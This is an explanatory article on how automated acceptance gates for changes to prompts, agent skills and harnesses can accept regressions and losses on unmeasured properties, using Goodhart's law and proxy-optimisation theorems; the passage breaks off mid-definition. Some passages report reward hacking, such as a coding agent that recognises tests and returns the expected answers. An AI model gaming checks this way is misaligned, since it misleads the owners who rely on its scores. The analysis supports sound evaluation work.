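# How a change can pass an automated acceptance test and still make a system worse

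## What is an automated accept/reject rule?

An automated accept/reject rule is a procedure that decides, from measured scores alone, whether a proposed change to a system replaces the version in use. Engineers also call it an acceptance rule or a gate. It works in a loop with whatever proposes the changes, which may be a programmer, a random search or an AI model.

The version in place when the loop starts is the incumbent. A generator proposes a candidate, which is either a change or the system that would result from it. The gate runs the candidate on a selection set, a finite collection of tasks or tests, and scores each result. It combines the scores into one aggregate score, usually a mean or a weighted sum, and compares it with a threshold. A candidate that clears the threshold becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the loop discards it and the old incumbent stays. The generator then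 proposes another candidate, often with a record of the failed tasks as part of its input.

The threshold can be a fixed pass mark, the same for every candidate, or a required gain over the incumbent. With a fixed pass mark, the gate can accept a candidate that scores lower than the version it replaces. A required gain prevents this for the aggregate score, but each accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent. If the gate accepts a candidate in the third round that breaks a feature, candidates in the fourth round are compared with a version in which that feature is already broken.

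### Where such loops run

In software development, a server typically runs a suite of tests on each proposed code change, and a common policy is to allow the merge only if every test passes. Companies that run websites show a new feature to a random share of their users and launch it if a metric such as purchases per visitor rises by more than chance would explain. The users in the experiment serve as a selection set.

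Prompt optimisers apply the same idea to the written instructions, or prompts, that steer a language model. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser in which a language model reads the record of a system's attempts at a task, works out what went wrong, and rewrites one of the prompts. The underlying model stays unchanged. A rewritten prompt joins a pool of candidates if its average score on a small batch of tasks beats its parent's average on the same batch. Unlike the simple loop, GEPA has no single incumbent. To choose the next parent, it takes the candidates that hold the best score on at least one validation task, drops any that another candidate dominates, and picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on many tasks. A prompt with a middling average can therefore still be chosen as a parent. When the allotted test runs are used up, GEPA returns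 the candidate with the highest average on a separate validation set.

Other loops edit agents, which are language models that act through tools, such as by running commands or searching files. Some agents carry a skill document, a text that sets out their workflow, rules for using tools and decision logic. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies the gate in loops that rewrite this document, and uses the optimiser SkillOpt as its baseline. According to the paper, SkillOpt limits how much one edit may change and stores failed edits, but keeps an edit whenever the aggregate validation score goes up. The paper adds that earlier methods, including GEPA, usually accept edits on the same basis. This fits GEPA's two comparisons of averages but leaves out how GEPA chooses parents.

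The editable part can be larger than one document. In *GUARD*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise its whole harness, which consists of the prompts, notes, rules and tools around a fixed AI model. The harness governs, among other things, whether the model checks the state of its environment before acting and how it recovers from a failed command. The scores need not come from an answer key either. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the task's prompt and tool descriptions into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. Afterwards, a reviewer grades the run against that checklist, running the checks that a computer can execute and leaving the rest to a language model's judgement.

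### The greedy rule

The simplest gate accepts any candidate whose measured score is higher than the incumbent's. Let D be a selection set of n tasks, and let v(S, x) equal 1 if system S solves task x and 0 if it does not. The mean score of S is

J(S) = (1/n) × Σ v(S, x), with the sum running over every task x in D.

For an incumbent S and a candidate S′, the greedy rule is

accept S′ if and only if J(S′) > J(S).

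Wang and colleagues write SkillOpt's gate in this form. On a set of 100 tasks, the smallest gain that passes is one task, so a candidate that solves 61 replaces an incumbent that solves 60. If scoring gives the same result every time, the rule guarantees only that J rises with each acceptance. The inequality depends only on how many tasks each version solves, not on which ones.

J is also an estimate of how well the system will perform on all the tasks it will meet, which is what an owner normally cares about. Agrawal and colleagues accordingly define the aim of optimisation as an expected score over a whole distribution of tasks. No gate can compute that expectation, because it has only a finite sample of tasks, which it uses repeatedly. Wang and colleagues call their validation set "held-out", but the gate scores every edit on it, so it is a selection set. A strictly held-out set contains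 only tasks that played no part in generating or selecting candidates, like the test set on which they report final scores.

### Proxies, regressions and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for what someone wants. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a notation that fits acceptance rules closely. The person in charge of a system has a goal G(s), where s is the system's state, but doesn't know enough to act on the goal directly. They use a metric M(s) instead and permit only states where M(s) ≥ c, a chosen threshold. This is a gate with a fixed pass mark. The greedy rule differs only in that c is the incumbent's latest score and a tie does not pass.

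The metric set is everything the gate measures. An unmeasured dimension is a property that matters to the system's owner but that the gate doesn't measure. GEPA, for example, uses a metric that scores each output from 0 to 1, such as exact match with a reference answer. If exact match is the only metric, the cost of a run and the tone of the answer are unmeasured dimensions.

A regression is something the incumbent did well and the candidate does worse, whether or not anyone measures it. Wang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a validation item that the current skill document solves and the edited one does not. This narrower definition makes regressions countable. Zhang and colleagues point to a related problem with using scores as feedback, which is that a score mixes behaviour that the latest edit broke with problems that the agent has never been able to solve. Both lower the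 score, but only the broken behaviour is a regression.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way that does not serve the goal behind it. *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* (Hood and Piotrowska) retells the standard illustration, which predates AI. In a cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, from the Soviet magazine *Krokodil*, a factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail, which no rule forbids. A coding agent does something similar when it writes a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A regression does not require reward hacking, because a candidate can do the rewarded work properly and still break something else.

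The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how the public's demand for money depended on incomes and interest rates, and the Bank used the result as one argument for lifting direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years the relationship for broad money had broken down. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that similar relationships failed in most developed countries at the time, and that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. In Manheim and Garrabrant's wording, any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea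 of accountability’*, restated Goodhart's law as a claim about every measure that becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took this up in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart and Strathern both claim that the number stops being a reliable guide to the goal, not that the goal itself gets worse. Manheim and Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law.

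### Where a loss can hide

The gate can miss a loss because the average hides it, because no metric measures it, or because it affects a protection that is not currently in use. For example, suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, and the gate scores it on 100 past requests, giving one point for each request it settles correctly.

A candidate settles five more of the requests about damaged parcels but fails four requests in foreign currencies that the incumbent got right. The score goes from 80 to 81, so the greedy rule accepts the candidate. The four failures don't show in the average, but anyone who compares the two versions request by request in the gate's own data will find them. Wang and colleagues make the general point that an edit passes if it wins one more item than it loses, however many it loses.

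Another candidate settles more requests correctly but writes curt replies that annoy customers. No metric in the set measures tone, so comparing the versions' scores request by request would not reveal the problem. The shop would have to start measuring tone to detect it.

Suppose the agent's instructions include a step to check whether the shop has already paid a refund, and none of the 100 past requests is a duplicate. An edit that removes this step does not lower the score. The score also stayed the same with the curt replies, but here the metric is adequate, because it would count a double payment as a wrong settlement. The problem is that the selection set contains no request that would trigger the check. Much of a harness may go untested for the same reason. For example, a rule for recovering from failed commands adds nothing to the score on tasks where no command fails.

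The form of the threshold affects whether a change that removes an idle protection can pass. Under the strict greedy rule, a candidate that only deletes the check is rejected because it ties with the incumbent. The deletion can pass only if it comes with a real improvement or causes one, for example because the check had been delaying a few legitimate refunds. Under a fixed pass mark, if the incumbent passes the test suite and no test exercises the check, the version without the check also passes.

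A gate can accept harmful edits even when the generator has no intent to cause harm. Suppose a generator proposes edits at random, and a third of the edits that raise the score also damage something the score doesn't measure. About a third of the accepted edits will then cause such damage, because the gate has no test that could tell them apart from the rest. A generator that learns from feedback is not random, but its feedback comes from the tasks it has just attempted, and its edits tend to address what went wrong there. Zhang and colleagues describe one result, which they call over-triggering, in which a person or model writes a broad rule to fix recent failures and the rule breaks tasks that already worked.

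Writing on Goodhart's law often describes a different situation, in which people notice the target and change their behavior in response. Hood and Piotrowska, who write about officials and budgets, attribute the effect at least partly to changed incentives for reporting, though they also note that Goodhart's formulation did not include the word "gaming". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the two situations. Two of their four mechanisms need only a threshold and can occur without anyone responding to it, while cases involving an opponent with its own goals fall into a separate category.

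## How can a change pass the threshold and make the system worse?

### Losses inside the average

Suppose the incumbent passes 80 of the 100 tests in a selection set. A candidate fixes 9 of the 20 failures and breaks 8 of the 80 successes. It passes 80 + 9 − 8 = 81 tests, so the greedy rule accepts it, even though it fails a tenth of the tests that the incumbent passed.

Call a test a win if the candidate passes it and the incumbent fails it, and a loss if it is the other way round. Tests that both versions pass, or both fail, cancel out of the comparison. With w wins and ℓ losses on n tests, the mean score changes by

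J(S′) − J(S) = (w − ℓ)/n.

This is why a candidate needs only one more win than losses to pass the greedy rule. Wang and colleagues call the mean a "lossy projection" of the test-by-test record. In this example, twenty records give the same score of 81, from one win with no losses to 20 wins with 19 losses. A candidate with 19 losses fails almost a quarter of the tests that passed before the change.

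The incumbent's score limits how much damage the mean can hide, because a candidate cannot win more tests than the incumbent fails. If the incumbent passes 95 tests out of 100, a candidate can have at most 5 wins, so it can't pass the greedy rule with more than 4 losses. If the incumbent passes 49, a candidate can break all 49, fix 50 of the other 51 and replace it with a score of 50, even though the two versions pass none of the same tests. A fixed pass mark below the incumbent's score allows more losses. With a pass mark of 75 and an incumbent at 80, a candidate with 20 wins and 25 losses still passes.

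Two common rates measure the damage. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which deals with upgrades of classifiers, calls such losses "negative flips" and divides their number by all items, which gives 8% here. Wang and colleagues divide by the items the incumbent solved, which gives 10%. Calculating either rate requires the results of both versions on every test, so the scores 80 and 81 are not enough.

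Whether this candidate is worse depends on how much each test matters. If they all matter equally, swapping eight solved problems for nine others is a small improvement, from 80 to 81. But a loss may matter more than a win. Wang and colleagues allow for this by subtracting λ points for every loss, where λ is at least 1, so the candidate's net gain becomes 9 − 8λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 1.125. The accepted candidate is therefore worse if a loss matters over an eighth more than a win, which may well be the case if users have built their work around the things that used to succeed. The candidate can also be worse if the tests represent unequal amounts of real use. If each broken test represents twice as many requests as each fixed one, the candidate fixes 9 units of traffic and breaks 16.

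Test results are less clear-cut for AI agents, because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it on the next attempt. Cortex, a tool that tests changes to a coding agent's instruction files, runs each task several times with the change and several times without it. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) defines the change on a task as the difference between the two pass rates. The gain G is the sum of the improvements, while the net change N is the sum of the changes across all tasks, so losses offset gains. G − N is the total regression, and D is the largest drop on any single task. If each of the 100 tests above runs once per version, G is 9, N is 1, the regression is 8 and D is 1, the largest value possible.

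D is useful because the total regression can also hide whether the losses are concentrated in one task. Suppose each task runs three times per version. A task that goes from two passes to none contributes 2/3 to the total regression. Two tasks that each go from two passes to one also contribute 2/3 together. Only the first case looks like a broken task, since the second could be chance. D is 2/3 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

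The choice of tests can hide losses completely. To save money, Cortex first tries a candidate only on relevant tasks that the current instructions fail. As Giampieri points out, this step cannot show what a change breaks, because it never runs the tasks that the current instructions pass. On the 20 tests that the incumbent fails, the candidate in the example would score 9 against 0 and look like a pure improvement. Cortex therefore runs the candidates that pass this step on the full set of valid tasks before it keeps any of them.

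### Losses outside the metric set

Suppose a company scores a coding agent from 0 to 1 on three components: the share of bugs it fixes (weighted 1/2), the accuracy of its documentation (1/4) and the share of tasks it finishes on time (1/4). The incumbent scores 0.80 on all three, and the pass mark for the aggregate score is 0.815. The company also cares whether its programmers can read and alter the agent's code, but the gate doesn't measure readability. Assume the agent's true value to the company is 0.7 times the aggregate score plus 0.3 times readability.

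| | Weight in the gate | Incumbent | Candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |
| Documentation | 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| On time | 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| Aggregate score | | 0.80 | 0.815 | +0.015 |
| Readability | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| True value | | 0.83 | 0.7505 | −0.0795 |

The candidate's aggregate is 0.43 + 0.19 + 0.195 = 0.815, which exactly meets the pass mark, so the gate accepts it. But its true value has fallen from 0.83 to about 0.75. The measured improvement is worth 0.7 × 0.015 = 0.0105 to the company, and a 0.035 drop in readability would cancel it. Readability actually dropped by more than eight times that amount.

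The candidate would still pass if the gate also rejected any change that lowers a component by more than 0.05, because the documentation score fell by 0.04 and the on-time score by 0.02. A limit of 0.03 would reject it, but only because the documentation score fell. If the documentation and on-time scores had stayed at 0.80 and the share of bugs fixed had risen to 0.83, the aggregate would again be 0.815 and no component would have fallen, but readability could still have dropped to 0.60.

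The candidate therefore has losses of both kinds, and fixing the two small measured declines would leave the fall in readability where it was.

### The shape of the acceptance region

The three measured components can serve as the coordinates of a point, so that every possible system lies somewhere in a cube with sides of length 1. The systems whose aggregate is exactly 0.815 form a plane that cuts through the cube:

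x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/4 = 0.815.

The gate accepts every point on the plane or on its higher-scoring side. A system that scores 0.815 on each component is on the plane, and so is one that fixes every bug and always finishes on time but scores only 0.26 for documentation.

The weights set the tilt of the plane. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) notes that the ratio of two weights in a linear score is the rate at which one component can substitute for the other. Here, a gain of 0.01 in bugs fixed makes up for a loss of 0.02 in documentation. Whoever chose the weights in effect chose that rate, whether or not they meant to.

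Economists and statisticians who build national indices have the same problem. In *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) compare ways of combining indicators of wellbeing into one number. They write that with an arithmetic mean, a surplus in one dimension can fully offset a deficit in another, so a country with uneven results can score as well as a balanced one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the standard term "compensatory" for methods that allow such offsets, and "non-compensatory" for methods in which a poor result on a critical dimension limits the overall result.

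The method of combining scores can decide a close case. The UN's Human Development Index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them and so penalises imbalance to some extent. With the same weights as before, the coding agent's geometric mean would be about 0.8137, just below the pass mark. A gate based only on the lowest component score would reject the candidate by a wider margin, because that score fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Both methods change which combinations of scores pass, but neither includes a measure of readability.

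Readability can be added as a fourth axis. It has a weight of zero, so the threshold's equation stays the same and its boundary runs parallel to the new axis. A candidate can move any distance along that axis without crossing the boundary. The limits on individual components are also parallel to the readability axis, so the candidate could pass them with readability at 0.60 or at 0.

The company's own standard, unlike the gate's, includes readability. A candidate is at least as good as the incumbent if 0.7 times its aggregate plus 0.3 times its readability is at least 0.83. A candidate with an aggregate of 0.815 therefore needs readability of at least 0.865, and one with a perfect aggregate of 1 still needs about 0.43. Candidates that pass the gate but miss this standard are worse than the incumbent. Raising the pass mark would exclude some of them but not all, because even a candidate with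 full marks on every measured component can have readability below 0.43.

### More data and better data

A larger selection set would not have prevented either loss by itself. Suppose the first gate uses 10,000 tests instead of 100, and the candidate still fixes 9% of them and breaks 8%. The mean rises by one percentage point, as before, and the larger sample makes that gain more certain. The greedy rule will accept the candidate again, even though it breaks 800 tests instead of 8.

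The gate's records still include the 800 losses, though, so paired tests and caps on regressions can check for them, but the records don't cover readability.

Econometricians distinguish these problems as statistical imprecision and identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the first formal statement of the distinction, in 1949. Statistical imprecision comes from having a finite sample and vanishes as the sample grows. Because an identification problem persists however large the sample becomes, Manski's remedy is better data rather than more data of the same kind.

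Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, give a short proof of the limit, which can be applied to the coding agent. Suppose two candidates have measured scores with the same distribution, but one has readability of 0.90 and the other 0.60. Suppose also that some formula could estimate readability from the scores, and became reliable for both candidates as the number of tests grew. The probability of an estimate within 0.1 of 0.90 would have to approach 1 for the first candidate, and the probability of an estimate within 0.1 of 0.60 would have to approach 1 for the second. But the scores have the same distribution, so the estimates do too. No estimate can be within 0.1 of both values, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1 and cannot both approach 1. The formula must fail for at least one of the candidates.

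Any gate that uses only those scores will therefore accept the two candidates with the same probability, no matter how it combines the scores or how many tests it runs.

The result depends on the scores having the same distribution. If unreadable code also took the agent longer to extend in later tasks, readability would affect the on-time score, and more data could help reveal the difference. The company could also ask a programmer to read the code later, even though the gate never scored its readability, but only if it kept the code as well as the scores.

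Partial identification, Manski's field, is the study of what can be concluded from data that don't fully determine the answer. Here the data determine only a range for each system's true value. The candidate's aggregate is 0.815 and its readability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so its true value lies between 0.5705 and 0.8705. The incumbent's lies between 0.56 and 0.86. Even when the measured scores are known perfectly, both ranges are 0.30 wide, because readability has a weight of 0.30 in the true value. To prefer the candidate on this evidence, the company has to assume something about how readability changed.

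### Are unmeasured losses as common as unmeasured gains?

People usually assume that unmeasured properties stay about the same, or that changes in them even out. If the gate ignores readability, for example, accepted changes should improve it as often as they harm it, leaving only the measured gains over many changes. This argument is reasonable, and it is correct under certain conditions.

Suppose every accepted candidate raises the aggregate by 0.015 and also moves readability up or down by 0.10, with equal probability. The true value then changes by 0.0105 + 0.03 = +0.0405 or by 0.0105 − 0.03 = −0.0195. Half of the acceptances make the system worse, but the average acceptance improves it by 0.0105, so a company that accepts many such changes ends up with a better system. The calculation depends on changes in readability averaging zero and being unrelated to changes in the measured scores.

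The first condition is doubtful when the incumbent is already good. A readability score of 0.90 can rise by at most 0.10 but can fall by 0.90. A model of evolution that Ronald Fisher published in 1930 gives a related result. Fisher represented an organism as a point whose coordinates are its traits, with one best point, and a mutation as a step in some direction. A very small random step has about an even chance of helping. But *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* explains that mutations with large effects almost always harm organisms near the best point. For example, if a single trait is 1 unit from its best value, a step of half a unit helps in one direction and harms in the other, but a step of 3 units harms in both, because it ends either 2 or 4 units from the best value. Large random edits to a carefully tuned system are therefore more likely to harm an unmeasured property than to improve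 it.

The second condition fails when measured gains use up something that the unmeasured property needs. Suppose the coding agent has ten minutes per task and divides them between fixing bugs and tidying its code. A generator proposes random changes to this division. Half of them move time towards fixing bugs, which raises the score and lowers readability. The other half move time towards tidying, which has the opposite effects. Although the proposals are balanced, the gate accepts only those that raise the score, so every accepted change makes the code harder to read.

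The same trade-off can happen with checks or effort instead of time. A candidate might skip a confirmation step to finish more tasks, or drop the explanations in its answers to fit in more attempts at a solution. The size of the trade-off determines whether the system gets worse overall. If each point gained in aggregate score lowers readability by b points, a gain of ΔA changes the true value by (0.7 − 0.3b) × ΔA, which is negative when b is greater than 7/3. In the worked example, b is 20. Theorems on incomplete objectives give more general conditions under which such trade-offs do harm.

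Coding agents read certain instruction files at every step, and Giampieri notes that each line in them costs money on every turn of every session. Adding a line raises this cost whether or not the line helps. If the gate measures only the pass rate, a change that solves one extra task can pass no matter how much text it adds.

The balance between good and bad acceptances can be put in a formula. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, suppose that a proposal is beneficial with probability π and then gains G on average, and that otherwise it loses L on average. G here is the average benefit of a good proposal, not Giampieri's sum over tasks. If the gate accepts beneficial proposals with probability α and harmful ones with probability β, the expected change is positive exactly when

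παG > (1 − π)βL.

A useful gate makes β much smaller than α. When the harm is only to an unmeasured property and does not affect the scores, α and β are equal and cancel out. Whether the system improves then depends only on what the generator proposes.

With the coding agent's numbers, the system can get worse even when most accepted candidates improve it. Suppose every accepted candidate raises the aggregate by 0.015. Most leave readability alone and add 0.0105 to the true value, but some resemble the worked example and subtract 0.0795. The average effect on the true value is negative once the harmful candidates make up more than 0.0105/(0.0105 + 0.0795), or about 12%, of all acceptances.

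Cheng and colleagues also report a real case in which a measured gain came with a loss elsewhere. Their agent repairs programs with the help of a written skill of exactly 360 characters. The gate required a gain on the current family of tasks and allowed almost no decline on families the agent had already seen. In the first round there were no earlier families to check, and the gate accepted a skill learned from errors in boundary conditions. When the agent used this skill only for boundary tasks, its average score on hidden tasks from all families, over the whole sequence, was 0.816, compared with 0.775 for an agent that never changed its skill. When the new skill replaced the old one for every task, the average was 0.713. The comparison doesn't separate the harm done by the new instructions from the loss of the old ones, but the agent could not fit both in 360 characters.

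## When does optimising an incomplete set of metrics cause harm?

The coding agent example assumed a trade-off between readability and the agent's scores, so readability fell as the scores rose. Several theorems describe when such a trade-off must occur and when the loss must exceed the gain. The oldest come from an economic model of employees whose pay depends on only part of their work.

### Paying for the measurable task

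*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In the model, an agent (the teacher) divides effort among several tasks. This effort costs the agent C and brings the principal (the school) a benefit B. The principal sees only noisy signals of effort, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each signal. C is strictly convex, B is strictly concave, and the agent dislikes uncertain pay. The agent chooses the effort that suits them best under the contract. The best contract maximises the two sides' combined surplus, which is B minus the costs of effort and risk.

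Suppose there are two tasks and only the first, teaching basic skills, produces a signal. If the best contract leaves some effort on both tasks, it pays for the first at the rate

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on the first and second tasks, r is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in the signal. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the marginal cost of each task rises as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The numerator is the net benefit of one more unit of effort on the first task. That unit is worth B₁, but it also changes effort on the second, unmeasured task by −C₁₂/C₂₂ units, each worth B₂. This change is a loss if C₁₂ is positive, which makes the tasks substitutes, and a gain if C₁₂ is negative, which makes them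 complements.

Suppose a teacher without a bonus puts 4 units of effort into each kind of teaching, and the benefit to the school is t₁ + 3t₂ (linear for simplicity). Let x and y be the changes in t₁ and t₂ from 4 units, and let the cost to the teacher be ½x² + ½y² + ½xy, which makes the tasks substitutes. A bonus of 0.75 per unit of the first task raises t₁ to 5 and lowers t₂ to 3.5. The measured result improves by a quarter, but the benefit falls from 16 to 15.5. The numerator of the formula is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so every positive bonus does harm in this case. If the last term of the cost is −½xy instead, the tasks are complements, and the same bonus raises t₂ to 4.5 and the benefit to 18.5.

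Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best bonus can be zero. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. The builder cares how much total effort the job takes, not how it is divided, and is content to give a certain amount without extra pay. Any bonus for punctuality shifts all the builder's effort to punctuality, while a penalty for punctuality shifts all of it away and reduces the total. The best linear contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

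With a gate, acceptance replaces the bonus, as in the earlier example of an agent that divides ten minutes between fixing bugs and tidying code. A fixed wage has no close counterpart, because a gate that ignored the scores would accept changes blindly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer who divides many tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. This result carries over better, since a company could assign tidying to a separate agent with its own time allowance, which the bug-fixing agent couldn't use up.

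*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, but the evaluation measures only K of them. Each dimension i has a true weight wᵢ, and each measured one also has a weight rᵢ in the evaluation. The effective weight the agent acts on is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the evaluation on its behaviour. If effort has diminishing returns, the agent puts less effort into every unmeasured dimension than the ideal allocation would, or none if the ideal allocation also gives it none. The proof uses the ratio of effective weight to true weight, which is lowest for unmeasured dimensions, at 1 − λ. Because the budget is fixed, effort moves away from them.

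An agent can under-invest in an unmeasured dimension and still improve on the incumbent, because under-investment is defined relative to the ideal allocation. Suppose an agent has ten minutes to divide between two tasks of weight 1, and a task that gets e minutes yields a quality of √e. With λ = ½ and an evaluation weight of 1, the agent spends 8 minutes on the measured task and 2 on the other, for a total quality of 4.24. The ideal allocation, an even split, would give 4.47. But an incumbent that spent 1 minute on the measured task and 9 on the other would total only 4, so a gate should accept the agent's allocation in its place.

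Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If every pair adds one dimension of quality, 10 tools have at least 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions and 40 tools have at least 820. An evaluation team that builds five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 200 of the 820. The covered share tends to zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. In the abstract, Wang and Huang make the stronger claim that the severity of reward hacking rises "without bound". Their index does not support this for any single dimension, because it stays at 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension no matter how many tools there are.

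### When optimisation drives out what the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an incomplete proxy must leave people worse off than before. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot receives a proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in J of the attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the others. The robot changes the world gradually through feasible states and eventually brings the proxy to its highest attainable value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value.

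The first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and so increase the proxy. The result does not by itself imply harm, because an omitted attribute's lowest value might be tolerable.

Their second theorem gives the condition under which optimisation eventually brings utility to any chosen level u or lower, for every incomplete proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute, provided that the attribute's floor is low enough. The condition, which is both necessary and sufficient, is that for every u the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). If the proxy reaches its highest values only intermittently, utility is sure to return to u or lower but need not stay there. Zhuang and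 Hadfield-Menell loosely describe compactness as the condition that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. They show that it holds, under some technical conditions, when each attribute brings less and less utility for the resources it takes.

Harm follows from compactness because compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can raise the proxy score further by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and raising a measured one. The new state scores higher than every feasible state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. The floor must be low enough to allow this step.

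Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
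|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

A greedy gate would accept every step down the table. The first step improves the system, the second cancels that improvement, and the third makes the system worse than it was at the start. If the system had started at 5 on every attribute, every accepted step would have made it worse.

The floor limits the damage. In this example utility ends at 14.14, which would be an improvement for any system that started lower. Metrics that run from 0 to 1 also have a floor, so they rule out the theorem's "arbitrarily low" utility but not a smaller loss. With readability at 0 and every other metric at 1, the coding agent would be worth 0.70, compared with the incumbent's 0.83. If readability's weight in the true value were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the unreadable agent would be better than the incumbent,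 at 0.90 compared with 0.81.

Measuring every attribute is not enough if the weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies proxies that increase with every attribute but trade them off differently from the true utility. If a very bad state in a bounded attainable set is the unique maximiser of some continuous, strictly increasing function of the attributes, optimising that function leads to that state. In the recommender example, suppose a proxy includes all four attributes but gives diversity and well-being a hundredth of the weight of the others. Its maximum is at about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and 0.07 each for diversity and well-being, where the true utility is 14.3, hardly better than if the proxy had left diversity and well-being out.

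A proxy can also do harm by including something it should not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either reach a terminal goal, which its designer wants, or stay at an instrumental goal, which matters only as a means. Reaching the terminal goal brings a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in a state with little reward. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the instrumental goal, the policy with the highest average reward is to stay there forever. A gate that gives a coding agent points for each test it writes, as well as for working software, risks the same outcome.

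### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several remedies work within their model, under the added assumptions that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value and use the true utility, with those values filled in, as the proxy. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. This is safe but can prevent gains that require changing the omitted attributes. In the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 each takes up 98 of the 100 units of resource together, so the total of revenue and engagement cannot improve, and utility stays at 16 instead of reaching 20.

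Another remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot may do anything that raises the proxy, because it could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny measured gain. The best result the person can guarantee is then zero gain, by switching the robot off immediately. The remedy therefore assumes an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as the measured gain requires.

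For an efficient robot, the person should measure the attributes with the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the increase in utility from one more unit of it, divided by the resources that unit takes. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any rise in a proxy made of these attributes also raises utility. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are all 0.1, and a further rise in the proxy is no longer guaranteed to raise utility. Optimising the proxy has changed which attributes are most sensitive, so beyond that point the person should measure diversity and well-being instead.

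Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. At each interval, the person measures the most and the least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed. In the example, this would first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, then trade well-being for engagement, and end at 20.

For a gate, this means revising the metric set or its weights between rounds, based on how the accepted changes have affected everything else. The proofs also show that to rank attributes by sensitivity, the owner needs to know the values of all of them, including those the gate does not measure. An ordinary gate also does not enforce efficiency, since a candidate can wreck an unmeasured property for no benefit and still pass because of an unrelated gain.

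### Proxies that never reverse the true order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, need no assumption about competition for resources. Their subject is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value under a reward function is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

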